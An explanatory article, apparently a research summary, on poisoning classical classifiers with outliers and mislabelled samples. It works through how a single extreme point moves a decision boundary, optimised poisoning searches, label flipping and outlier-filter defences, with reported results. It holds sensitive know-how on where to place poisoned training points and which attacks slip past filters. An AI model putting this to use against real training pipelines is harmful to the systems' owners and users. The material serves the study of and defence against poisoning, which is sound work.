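# Poisoning a classifier with outliers and ambiguous training samples

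## Background: what moves a decision boundary

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or malicious or benign for an executable file. It learns from training examples, each of which pairs a list of numbers describing an input (its features) with the input's class (its label). The decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The training examples determine this boundary, so anyone who can add examples can move it. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to make the trained model worse, or wrong in a way the attacker has chosen. The clean data are the examples the attacker has not touched, and the poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones.

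Outliers, examples that lie far from others with the same label, are the obvious tool for moving a decision boundary. Statisticians worried about them long before anyone attacked a classifier. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the subject to work on linear regression in the 1960s and 1970s. Whether an outlier moves the boundary depends largely on how the training procedure scores mistakes.

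### Training as minimising average loss

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus an offset, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The product y·f(x), called the margin of the example, is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size grows with distance from the boundary. A loss function turns the score and the label into a penalty. Training searches for the weights and offset that minimise the average penalty over all training examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, call this empirical risk minimisation and treat supervised learning algorithms in general as versions of it with different loss functions.

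Each example contributes one term to the average penalty. The example's pull is the slope of that term, or how much the penalty would change if a weight changed slightly. At the trained solution, the pulls cancel. When an example is added, they no longer cancel, and the boundary shifts until they do again.

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to minimize hinge loss while keeping its weights small. Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), is zero when y·f(x) is at least 1 and grows linearly as y·f(x) falls below 1. Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), has almost the same shape, but with the corner rounded off. Squared loss, (y − f(x))², is used in ordinary regression and penalizes any gap between the score and the label. An example at x = 200, scored by the single-feature classifier f(x) = x, illustrates the difference.

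| Loss | Penalty if the label is wrong | Pull on the weight | Penalty if the label is right | Pull on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 201 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | 200 | 200 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Squared | 40,401 | 80,400 | 39,601 | 79,600 |

At this distance the label barely changes the squared loss. A score of 200 overshoots the target of +1 by 199, and training lowers the weight to reduce the overshoot, even though the classifier already had the example right. A least-squares line fitted to the labels of 200 clean examples, half centred on −2 and half on +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, puts the boundary at 0. Adding one correctly labelled example at 200 moves the boundary to 0.66 and raises the error rate on the right-hand class from 2.3% to about 9%. The same example adds nothing to an SVM's penalty and does not move its boundary.

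In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) express a training example's pull in logistic regression as its features multiplied by a factor. The factor runs from 0, for examples safely on the right side of the boundary, to 1, for examples far on the wrong side. Because the factor levels off, only the features keep growing with distance. An attacker therefore wants examples with both extreme features and a wrong label. When Koh and Liang left the factor out of the calculation for a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, they overestimated the influence of many training images whose true influence was close to zero.

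Hinge and logistic loss grow without limit as an example moves farther onto the wrong side of the boundary. If an example has a very large negative margin, the best available solution lowers the loss on that example even though this raises the loss on ordinary ones. *Ranking via Robust Binary Classification and Parallel Parameter Estimation in Large-Scale Data* (2014) gives this intuition. In *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014) make the same criticism of the SVM, whose boundary depends mainly on the examples it misclassifies. One remedy is to clip the hinge loss at 1, which gives the ramp loss, so that an example far on the wrong side adds no more to the loss than one just across the boundary. However, the average loss then has more than one local minimum, and training can stop at one that is not the lowest.

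Letting well-classified examples keep some influence on the boundary may even be useful. *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020) compared logistic and hinge loss on 200 synthetic points in two dimensions, with many outliers in one class, and found that logistic loss gave a better boundary. The paper tentatively attributes this to correctly classified examples with a margin above 1. These have no hinge loss but a small logistic loss, so under logistic loss the many such examples still help to hold the boundary in place.

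Plain hinge loss is also safe under some conditions. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) shows that minimising it gives negligible error on clean data even when an adversary mislabels a constant fraction of the examples. The result assumes that inputs have length 1 and d features, that a linear boundary separates the classes with a gap of at least C/√d for some constant C, and that the examples within each class are spread about evenly in all directions. The condition on length matters here because it rules out the example at 200.

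### One added point, worked through

A minimal example has one feature and two classes. Each class has 100 training examples in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred near −2 for the left class and +2 for the right. The classifier averages the training examples with each label to find that class's centre, then assigns an input to the class with the nearer centre. Its boundary is midway between the two centres, at 0. An input is misclassified only if it lies more than 2 standard deviations from its class mean in the direction of the other class, so the error rate is 2.3%. Because an average minimises the total squared distance to the examples, this classifier belongs with those that use squared loss, and each example pulls on its class centre in proportion to its distance from it.

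An attacker now adds one example at 200 and labels it as left class. The 101 left-class examples sum to 100 × (−2) + 200 = 0, so the left centre moves from −2 to 0. The right centre stays at +2, and the boundary moves to 1. A right-class input is misclassified if it falls more than 1 standard deviation below +2, which happens 15.9% of the time. A left-class input is misclassified if it falls more than 3 standard deviations above −2, which happens 0.1% of the time. The average error is 8.0%, three and a half times the original, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

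| Added examples, all with the left label | Left centre | Boundary | Right-class error | Left-class error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One at 6 | −1.92 | 0.04 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 33 at 6 | −0.02 | 0.99 | 15.7% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| One at 200 | 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| One at 604 | 4 | 3, sides swapped | 15.9% | nearly 100% | 57.9% |

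In the table, the class centre shifts by the added examples' share of the class times their distance from the centre. One example out of 101, at a distance of 202, moves the centre by 2 and the boundary by half of that. If valid inputs stop at 6, the distance is only 8, and a single example moves the boundary by 0.04. The attacker can compensate by adding more examples, but needs 33, a poisoning rate of 16.5%, to match the effect of one example at 200. Such limits can come from the data (a pixel has a maximum brightness) or from an outlier filter, a rule that discards unusual examples before training. The width of the valid range is a rough first measure of how exposed a dataset is.

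Moving the boundary to 1 also harms only one class. It lowers accuracy on the right class by 13.6 percentage points and raises it on the left class by 2.1. Equal attacks on both classes cancel out. For instance, adding one example at 100 with the left label and one at −100 with the right label leaves the boundary at 0.

The one-sidedness in these two rules carries over to at least one other learner. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) studies an SVM that must classify every training example correctly with the widest possible gap, on data with far more features than examples. Outliers in the two classes push the boundary in opposite directions, and at most one class can end up misclassified. Symmetric contamination narrows the gap but leaves the classifier's limiting predictions unchanged.

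The "share times distance" rule applies to learners that average, and to poison placed along the line between the classes. Nakayama studies an SVM with outliers that lie in directions unrelated to the line joining the two class means. There, m outliers at the same squared distance D from the midpoint between the classes act like one outlier at squared distance D/m, so adding outliers still increases their effect. But nearer outliers do more harm, and sufficiently remote ones do almost none, because the SVM can put a remote point on its proper side with only a tiny change of weights, while a close one requires a larger change. Once m exceeds 4D/Δ, where Δ is the squared distance between the class means, the genuine examples of the contaminated class lose all weight in the limiting solution and the outliers alone represent it. With D equal to Δ, five outliers are enough.

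### Influence, leverage and breakdown

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad, has had names for these effects for decades.

The influence function gives the change in an estimate per unit of weight placed on a new example at x. For the left centre it is x + 2, so an example at 200 has an influence of 202, and multiplying by a weight of 1/101 gives the shift of 2. The influence grows without bound as x increases. For models trained on a smooth loss, Koh and Liang use the general form −H⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the example's pull and H is the curvature of the average loss, or how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when the parameters move. They describe the curvature term as the "resistance" of the other examples, so an example moves the model a long way if it pulls in a direction in which the rest of the data hardly vary. To check the formula,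 they removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified digit, retrained a logistic regression model each time, and found that the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

Leverage measures how far an example's features lie from the rest, regardless of its label, and therefore how much the example can affect a least-squares fit. The maximum leverage is 1, and in a least-squares fit to the 201 examples above, the example at 200 has a leverage of 0.98, while the clean examples average 0.005.

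An estimate's breakdown point is the share of bad data it can absorb before it becomes useless. For the class centre, that share approaches zero as the dataset grows, because a single example placed beyond 402 moves the left centre past the right one and swaps the two sides, even if the other 200 examples are clean. The resulting classifier, shown in the last row of the table, does worse than a coin toss. Least squares has the same weakness. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a classic example in which the clean points follow the line y = 2x and one outlier, at x = 5 and y = 1.2, makes the fitted line almost perpendicular to that line. For classifiers in general, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a single poisoned example can in some cases change the model arbitrarily if the defender trains on all the data.

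Replacing averages with medians raises the breakdown point to 50%, the maximum. If the classifier in the worked example used class medians as its centres, one example at 200 would move the boundary by less than 0.01. The 33 examples at 6 would still move it by about 0.2, because a median is less sensitive to how far away the added examples are than to how many there are. A high breakdown point therefore keeps the estimate from collapsing but does not guarantee that it is accurate. Papernot and colleagues cite a limit by Kearns and a co-author that applies to every learning algorithm, which can guarantee an error rate of ε only if the adversary controls at most ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For 10% error, the limit is about 9% of the data.

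### Kinds of atypical sample

Hammoudeh and Lowd sort anomalous training examples by origin: natural causes such as measurement error or rare but genuine cases, labelling mistakes, and malice. Origin matters to an investigator, but an example's position and label matter more for predicting how the boundary will move. An honest mistake at 200 does the same damage as a planted one.

Some examples are atypical because their features lie far from everything else. Such an example is dangerous under squared loss whatever its label, but under hinge loss only if its label is wrong. Others have ordinary features and the wrong label, such as an input at +2, the middle of the right-hand class, that is labelled as left. Label flipping creates examples of this second kind, because the attacker changes labels and leaves the features alone. Flipping that one example moves the boundary in the worked case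 by only 0.02, but inspecting the features could not reveal it. For classification, *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency* (2012) identifies potential outliers as cases with large negative margins. This definition includes the mislabelled example if it lies deep enough in the other class, but excludes the far-off example with the correct label.

Planted clusters are groups of poisoned examples that sit close together and share a label, like the 33 at 6. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that related examples often affect a prediction as a group, with a total effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A defender who removes one example at a time and measures the change will therefore tend to underestimate a cluster's effect, because the other examples, 32 in this case, keep the boundary where it is.

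Ambiguous samples lie between two classes, or among the examples of another class, so their correct label is unclear or contested. For example, an input at 0 with the left label shifts the boundary between class centres by only 0.01. The same input has more influence under hinge loss. The classifier f(x) = x gives it a score of 0 and therefore a penalty of 1 under either label, so it pulls on the offset b at full strength, while a correctly labelled right-class example at 3 exerts no pull. A filter based only on distance from the data will therefore miss some influential examples.

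### What attackers know and what they can reach

Some published attacks are indiscriminate, meant to raise the error over all inputs, while others target chosen inputs or groups. They also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, and most assume a lot. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system completely, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker usually collects similar data, trains a stand-in model and designs the poison against that model. It concedes that the white-box assumption is not always realistic, but defends it as a way to find the worst case. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of both the clean data and the defender's algorithm, arguing that relying on secrecy is poor security.

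The attacker's capabilities are usually more limited. Papernot and colleagues distinguish injecting new examples from modifying existing ones. They also distinguish attackers who control only labels from those who control features too. Steinhardt and colleagues allow only injection, because systems constantly take in new data, whereas changing stored records would require a break-in. The attacker in the worked example doesn't need to break in, and needs to know only which side the other class lies on and how large a value the system will accept. Optimised attack points, which a search procedure positions for maximum damage, generally require more knowledge.

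The best-documented way to poison training data is to submit it as an ordinary user. Steinhardt and colleagues observe that when a system trains on what its users submit, an attacker can inject data by creating an account. Their examples include product reviews, social media feedback and insurance claims. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn language from conversations with the public, and in 2016 it learned offensive statements from them. Cinà and colleagues list Tay among their real cases, along with a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under an antisemitic caption to corrupt Google's image search. The second case is closer to the attacks on classifiers because it combines real features with a wrong label. Both cases are evidence that outsiders can reach the data, but they provide little information about how many submissions it takes to move a boundary,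 or how far it moves.

Systems that retrain continually are even easier to poison. Papernot and colleagues report that attacks on such systems are common in spam detection and network intrusion detection. They describe an attack by Kloft and a co-author on a detector that flags any input too far from the average of its training data. The detector regularly recalculates this average from a sliding window of recent data, so an attacker who keeps sending suitable inputs can gradually move the average, and the boundary with it, towards inputs the detector should flag.

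## One extreme point against a linear classifier, and the filter that removes it

The earliest poisoning attacks, including the one on the sliding-window detector, exploited the workings of a particular spam filter or anomaly detector. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, turned the choice of a poisoned example into a search problem, and Cinà and colleagues describe their attack as the pioneering one of this kind. The search moves a mislabelled example in small steps to a place where it badly damages an SVM. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, extended the method to classifiers that also choose which features to use. Neither attack limits how odd its examples look. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning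 Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, showed that a simple outlier filter can therefore undo most of the damage, provided the defender has trusted data, meaning examples that the defender has checked and the attacker cannot influence.

### Two nested problems

The defender's problem is ordinary training. Given the clean data D and the poisoned examples P, the defender looks for the weights w that minimise the training loss. The attacker's problem has the defender's problem inside it. The attacker wants to choose P so that the weights the defender ends up with do as badly as possible on a separate set of validation data V, drawn from the same source as the clean data:

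- Defender: w*(P) = the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)
- Attacker: choose P, from among the valid inputs, to maximise L(V, w*(P))

The poisoned examples affect the attacker's loss only by changing w*, so the attacker cannot judge a candidate example without working out what the defender would learn from it. Problems of this form are called bilevel, and they are hard to solve exactly even when the defender's own training problem is easy, so attackers use a local search instead. They start with a copy of a genuine example, give it the wrong label, and keep that label fixed. At each step, they move the example in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, stopping when the gains become negligible. The search ends at a good position, but not necessarily the best one.

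Finding that direction requires knowing how the validation loss changes with the weights, which is easy to calculate, and how far the trained weights shift to rebalance the pulls when the poisoned example moves, which depends on the curvature term in Koh and Liang's influence function. For an SVM, the calculation is valid only as long as no training example changes its role, for instance by crossing from the safe side of the margin to the wrong side. Biggio and colleagues therefore take many tiny steps and update the SVM after each. Their search can stall if the starting point lies too close to the class whose label it bears. The SVM may then place it on the safe side of the margin, where it has no hinge loss and exerts no pull for the search to improve.

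### Why the search pushes the point outward

A mislabelled point has more influence on a linear classifier the farther out it lies, as with the example at 200. Moving the point outward shifts the defender's weights a little more, which raises the validation loss, and the next calculation usually favours another step in much the same direction. The attacker's objective includes no reward for keeping the point near the genuine data. Biggio and colleagues found that the error surface for a linear SVM is unbounded, and they had to stop the search when the point moved too far from the training data. Later versions of the search add a projection step that moves any point outside the range of valid inputs back to the edge of that range, which is where the point typically ends up.

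The outward drift comes from the linear score, so it does not affect every classifier. Biggio and colleagues ran the same search against an SVM with a curved boundary, which scores an input by its similarity to training examples. Similarity falls quickly with distance, so a very remote point has almost no effect on this classifier because no genuine input resembles it. The search settled at a local maximum without needing a limit on how far the point could move.

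Paudice and colleagues illustrate the linear case with two features and two bell-shaped classes, centred at −1.5 and +1.5 on the horizontal axis. Each class has a variance of 0.6 in both directions and 25 training points. The classifier uses least squares with a small penalty on the size of its weights, and the attacker may add one point anywhere in a box from −4 to 4 on both axes. The validation loss rises as the point moves away from the genuine data, and the point ends up on the edge of the box, where it visibly turns the decision boundary.

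We can roughly estimate the effect of such a point by assuming that the averages and spreads of the 50 clean points match the two bell curves exactly, and by leaving out the penalty on the weights. The clean boundary is then the vertical axis, and the error rate is 2.6%.

| Position of one added point with the left-hand label | Effect on the boundary | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Vertical, at 0 | 2.6% |
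| (4, 0) | Shifts right by 0.12 | 2.8% |
| (4, 4) | Tilts by 28 degrees | 4.4% |
| (10, 10), outside the box | Tilts by 43 degrees | 7.9% |

The corner of the box is a much better place for the attacker's point than the middle of its right-hand side. The clean points vary a good deal horizontally, because the two classes sit apart on that axis, but little vertically, so they constrain the vertical weight only weakly. The search finds the corner because its calculation includes the curvature of the training loss. An attacker who thought only of pushing the boundary towards the other class would miss it.

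### What the first experiments found

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear SVMs on 100 images to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. In the runs they show in detail, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each search started with an image whose label had been flipped but whose pixels were unchanged. The error at that point was well below the final figure, so most of the increase came from changing the pixels. The altered images also came to look more like the digit on their label. For instance, the bottom of a 7 labelled as 1 straightened.

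These figures are striking for a poisoning rate of 1%, but the training sets were tiny. With 100 images and 784 features, the clean data barely constrain the classifier in many directions, like the vertical direction in the two-feature example. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with more poison and averaged over random samples, the error grew steadily with the amount of poison but varied widely from run to run. They attribute the variation to the small samples.

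Xiao and colleagues chose a more realistic target, a detector of malicious PDF files. Its features are counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. The researchers trained three linear classifiers with squared loss, which differ only in how they penalise large weights. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero and so selects a subset of features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squares, which shrinks the weights and spreads them more evenly. The elastic net combines both penalties. Each training set had 300 files and each test set 5,000.

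When poison made up 20% of the final training set, the attack raised LASSO's error from about 2% to about 20%, and the other two classifiers' error by slightly less. That is 75 added files, or a poisoning rate of 25% by the definition used here. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did far less harm. This evidence is firmer than the single runs on digits because Xiao and colleagues averaged over five training sets and tested each classifier on thousands of files.

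Feature selection broke down much earlier than accuracy did. Xiao and colleagues compared the most heavily weighted features before and after the attack, using an index that equals 1 when the two lists match and 0 when they overlap only as much as expected by chance. For the top 30 of 114 features, chance alone gives an overlap of about 8. With LASSO and the elastic net, the index fell close to 0 when poison made up less than 5% of the training set, or fewer than 16 files. By then, an analyst who treated the selected keywords as signs of malware would be relying on a nearly random list. Ridge regression's selection was more stable, probably because it spread weight more evenly across features.

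An attacker outside the laboratory may not need the defender's data, because in the PDF experiment poison designed on a separate sample of 300 files worked about as well as poison designed on the real training set. The defender also chooses the range of valid inputs. Xiao and colleagues capped every keyword count at 20 without hurting accuracy on clean data, and they warn that without a cap an attacker could add keywords indefinitely and influence training arbitrarily. The 20% error occurred even with this cap in place.

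Labels are a harder obstacle for the attacker. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the attacker controls the label of the injected point. The sender of an email lacks that control when a spam filter learns from its users' judgements, and antivirus software may label the files that a malware detector learns from. The attacker then needs an example that is extreme in the right direction and that the labeller will get wrong. The attacker must also build a real example with the chosen feature values, which is straightforward for an image but can be difficult for other data.

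### A filter fitted on trusted data

Before 2018, one established defence was to train the classifier with and without each new example and reject those that made it worse. Paudice and colleagues object that so much retraining is impractical for large datasets. Another method requires the defender to know in advance what fraction of the data is poisoned. The filter Paudice and colleagues propose needs neither the retraining nor that fraction, and it does not depend on which classifier the defender later trains.

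The defender splits the trusted data by label and fits one outlier detector to each class. Each detector gives more unusual examples higher scores. The defender scores the trusted examples and sets each class's threshold at a high percentile of those scores, for example the 99th, so that about 1% of genuine examples should fall above it. For each new batch of untrusted data, the defender scores every example with the detector for its label, discards those that score above that class's threshold, and trains on the rest. A lower percentile restricts the poison more but also discards more genuine data.

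Each class needs its own detector. A 7 labelled as 1 is an ordinary image of a digit, so a single detector fitted to all digits would have no basis for flagging it. A detector fitted only to trusted 1s may flag it.

Paudice and colleagues compared five detectors, three of which measure distance. The simplest scores an example by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the trusted data. The second does the same within a random sample of only 20 trusted examples, drawn afresh for each example it scores. The third uses the distance to the nearest member of one fixed random sample of 20. Sampling saves computation because the detector doesn't have to compare every new example with every trusted one. The fourth detector, a one-class SVM, finds the flat surface that best separates the trusted examples from the origin and scores an example by its position relative to that surface.

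The fifth, the local outlier factor, estimates how tightly packed the data are around the example and around its neighbours, and assigns a high score if the neighbours are in a much denser region. This can detect an example just outside a tight group, at a distance that would be normal in a sparser part of the data. Estimating local densities takes more data and computation than measuring distances.

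### What the filter recovered

The first test used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. Paudice and colleagues removed duplicates and reduced each email to 54 features that record whether particular words occur in it. In each of ten random splits, they used 200 emails to train a least-squares classifier, another 200 as trusted data, and 400 as the attacker's validation data. The second test separated 1s from 7s in MNIST, with 800 training images, 800 trusted images, and 1,000 for the attacker. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm but did not account for the filter. The poisoning rates here follow the usual definition, so 20% means 40 added emails or 160 added images. All the filters in the table use the 99th percentile.

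| Filter | Spambase error, no poison | Spambase error, 20% poison | MNIST error, no poison | MNIST error, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| Distance to fifth-nearest trusted example | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| The same, within 20 drawn afresh each time | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| Distance to nearest of 20 fixed examples | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
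| One-class SVM | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.079 |

On Spambase, the distance filters brought the error back to about 0.115, compared with 0.112 on clean data without a filter. With the fifth-nearest-neighbour filter, the error stayed at 0.114 at every poisoning rate from 0% to 20%, which suggests that the filter removed every poisoned email. This is a little surprising because each feature is either 0 or 1, so no email can be extreme in any single feature the way a point at 200 is. The poisoned emails presumably stood out because they combined words in ways that genuine emails with the same label do not.

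The unfiltered attack did far more harm on MNIST, where it raised the error to 0.391, not much better than guessing. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of training images relative to the number of features. The filters removed most of the damage here too, but left the error at about 0.07, almost twice the clean level. Either some poisoned images passed the filter, or the poison had already distorted the choice of how strongly to penalise large weights, which Paudice and colleagues made using data that contained mislabelled images. The loss of genuine images cannot explain the remaining error, since filtering clean data raised the error by only 0.002.

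The 0.391 is best read as the damage to a defender who neither filters the data nor retunes that penalty, because Paudice and colleagues kept the penalty's strength fixed whatever the amount of poison. They suspect that this is why the unfiltered error varied so much between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.16. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) argue that most earlier studies, including those by Biggio and Xiao, made the same simplification and so overstated what an attacker can do. In their experiments, the defender chose the penalty's strength by checking performance on a small trusted set, while the attacker, who knew this, tried to upset that choice as well. The defender's chosen penalty grew stronger as the poison increased, which dampened the attack. A fixed penalty did worse, because it either left the classifier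 brittle under attack when it was too weak or reduced accuracy in the absence of an attack when it was too strong.

The local outlier factor had the lowest error on Spambase and the highest of the five on MNIST. Its lead over the simplest distance filter on Spambase is only 0.003, much smaller than the variation between splits, which was about 0.01. The evidence for its weakness on MNIST is stronger, although the gap is clear only at stricter thresholds. At the 99th percentile it is level with the one-class SVM. At the 90th percentile its error under 20% poison rises to 0.155, compared with 0.079 for the fifth-nearest-neighbour filter. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating density in high-dimensional data. With 784 features and a few hundred trusted images per class, every image is far from every other, so estimates of local density become unreliable. Distances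 also lose some of their meaning in such data, but a distance filter can still detect a badly misplaced example if it is farther from the trusted images than genuine ones are.

At the strict 90th-percentile threshold, the local outlier factor also seems to have discarded genuine images that the classifier needed, since it raised the error to 0.049 on clean MNIST images. Removing genuine images leaves any surviving poison as a larger share of the training set, so a defender who tightens the threshold of an unreliable detector may be worse off.

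In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested several existing attacks and found that none could evade the outlier filters they considered. This supports the finding that attacks of this kind are easy to filter. But all of this evidence concerns attackers who ignored the filter, so we can infer little from it about attackers who adapt to it.

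### Flipped labels do less damage but survive the filter

Paudice and colleagues tested the same filter against two kinds of label flipping. In the random version, the attacker flips the labels of random training examples. In the informed version, the attacker picks the examples whose flipped labels would most contradict a classifier trained on the clean data.

On Spambase, random flips at 20% raised the error from 0.112 to 0.180, slightly less than the 0.195 that the optimised points achieved. The filter with 20 fixed trusted examples reduced the error from the optimised points to 0.116, removing about 95% of the added error. It reduced the error from random flips only to 0.149, removing less than half of what they had added. With the filter in place, the cruder attack was therefore much more harmful. Ranking these attacks by the damage they do to an undefended classifier would put them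 in the wrong order for anyone who runs even a basic filter.

The filter worked against informed flips on MNIST but had only a limited effect on Spambase, probably because the classes overlap more in Spambase. Few genuine 7s look like a 1, so a 7 relabelled as 1 tends to lie far from the trusted 1s. Spam and legitimate emails share much of their vocabulary, and even the clean classifier gets 11% of them wrong, so a relabelled email can lie close to other emails with its new label. Random flips were harder to detect than informed ones because many of them fall on examples that were already close to the other class.

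Paudice and colleagues also tried a method designed for wrong labels. It keeps all the data and changes the loss function to allow for label errors in each class, at rates the defender has to guess or infer. It handled informed flips on MNIST well, but under random flips on Spambase it produced a higher average error than training with no defence. So neither defence reliably protects a classifier where the classes overlap.

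### What trusted data means in practice

Every result for the filter assumes that the defender already has clean examples from each class. In these experiments the defender used 200 trusted emails to vet 200 untrusted ones, and 800 trusted images to vet 800. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with enough trusted data could train on it and ignore the rest. That would have been the better choice here. The trusted emails and images came from the same random splits as the clean training data and were equal in number, so a classifier trained on them alone should have an error of about 0.112 on Spambase and 0.037 on MNIST. The filtered classifier had an error of 0.07 on MNIST. The experiments show that the filter recognises the poison, but they do not test it where a defender would need it, with only a small trusted set to vet a much larger stream of data.

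Some evidence suggests that a small trusted set could be enough. The detector that compared each example with 20 fixed trusted examples did almost as well as the one that used all of them. However, it still needed the remaining trusted examples to set its threshold, and a 99th percentile means little without at least 100 scores per class. Coverage of the classes may also matter as much as the number of trusted examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned image datasets, found that the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number.

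Other defences that rely on trusted data need a lot of it. Han and colleagues list several that assume 100 or 1,000 verified examples, and one, *De-Pois* (2021), that by default assumes 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images for a common benchmark of small photographs. The accuracy of *De-Pois* falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. Someone has to check each example carefully, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the trusted set.

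The trusted set must also be clean, because very little contamination can break some defences. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) placed poisoned examples in the trusted sets of five defences for image classifiers. One detector caught 99.95% of the poisoned images when all 100 of its trusted images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Another defence, which trains a classifier despite wrong labels, was more robust. With 20 of its 100 trusted examples mislabelled, accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, still above the 70% of an undefended classifier. Zeng and colleagues did not test the filter described here, but its variants should also differ in how much contamination they tolerate. If the score is the distance to the nearest trusted example, one poisoned example in the trusted set is enough to admit others placed beside it, whereas it takes five if the score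 is the distance to the fifth-nearest.

Whether people can guarantee a clean set by inspection depends on the attack. Zeng and colleagues found that professional annotators were good at spotting poison with wrong labels, and much better than automated methods, though they still missed many cases. When the attacker had altered an image slightly and left its label correct, the annotators did little better than chance. The attacks on linear classifiers above, whether they use optimised points or flipped labels, produce wrongly labelled samples. A careful reader therefore has a fair chance of keeping these out of a small trusted set, including the flipped emails that the distance filter lets through.

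Trusted data also go out of date. Paudice and colleagues intend the filter for systems that retrain from time to time because their inputs change. For a detector fitted on last year's mail, a new kind of legitimate email will at first be as much of an outlier as a poisoned one. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can defeat attackers without also rejecting genuine examples that don't resemble it. Experiments on random splits of a fixed dataset can't settle this, because the trusted and untrusted examples come from the same source at the same time. A defender who retrains every month would also have to check new examples every month.

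## Wrong labels on the points farthest from the boundary

An attacker who can change labels but not features has to choose which examples to relabel. *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024) relabels the training examples farthest from the decision boundary and compares the damage across six types of classifier. The journal version, *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2025), gives the same headline figures.

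The attacker knows the training data and the type of classifier but not its settings, so they train a substitute of the same type. They then rank the examples by distance from the substitute's boundary and give the farthest ones a different label. Paracha and colleagues relabelled 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the whole dataset, so at 15% there are 15 wrong labels for every 85 right ones.

### What counts as far

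The chosen examples become outliers only once they carry the wrong label, because they then lie far from the other examples with that label. A quarter of a dataset can hardly consist of outliers in the usual sense. Iris, the smallest of the three datasets, holds four measurements for each of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. One species, setosa, stands well apart from the other two, so even an ordinary setosa is far from any boundary. With two classes, the attack closely resembles the informed label flipping that Paudice and colleagues had already tested against their filter.

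The definition of distance also depends on the type of model. For the SVM and the multilayer perceptron (a small neural network), it is the classifier's score. For Gaussian naive Bayes, it comes from the probability that the model assigns to its answer. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier gives an input the most common label among the k closest training examples. For this model, an example's distance is how far it is from the farthest of its k neighbours, so the examples with the largest distances are isolated ones, which are outliers in the ordinary sense.

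A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes/no tests on single features, and Paracha and colleagues used the number of tests an example passes through as its distance from the boundary. For a random forest, which combines the answers of several trees, they averaged that number over the trees. The number of tests is a doubtful substitute for distance and may even be higher for points closer to the boundary. A single test separates setosa from the other species, while the flowers that need the most tests are those where the other two species overlap. The trees may therefore have received wrong labels on ambiguous flowers while other models received them on clear cases. Any comparison between the model types reflects differences in the poison as well as in their sensitivity to it.

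### How much accuracy fell

The other two datasets are MNIST, this time with all ten digits and 70,000 images, and ISIC, 603 skin-lesion images that the researchers reduced to 20 features and four classes. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. A dash means the paper shows the result only as a curve or does not give the starting accuracy.

| Model | Iris, 15% relabelled | Iris, 25% | MNIST, 25% | ISIC, 25% |
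|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 56.07 | 36.84 | – | – |
| k-nearest neighbours | 22.81 | 40.35 | – | – |
| Random forest | 17.52 | – | – | 25.75 |
| Decision tree | 12.28 | 31.6 | 15.18 | 17.88 |

The random forest ended at 82.38% accuracy on MNIST, and nearest neighbours at 63% on ISIC. Paracha and colleagues describe the SVM and the perceptron as not very sensitive, although the perceptron failed on Iris at 15%. They call decision trees and random forests resilient.

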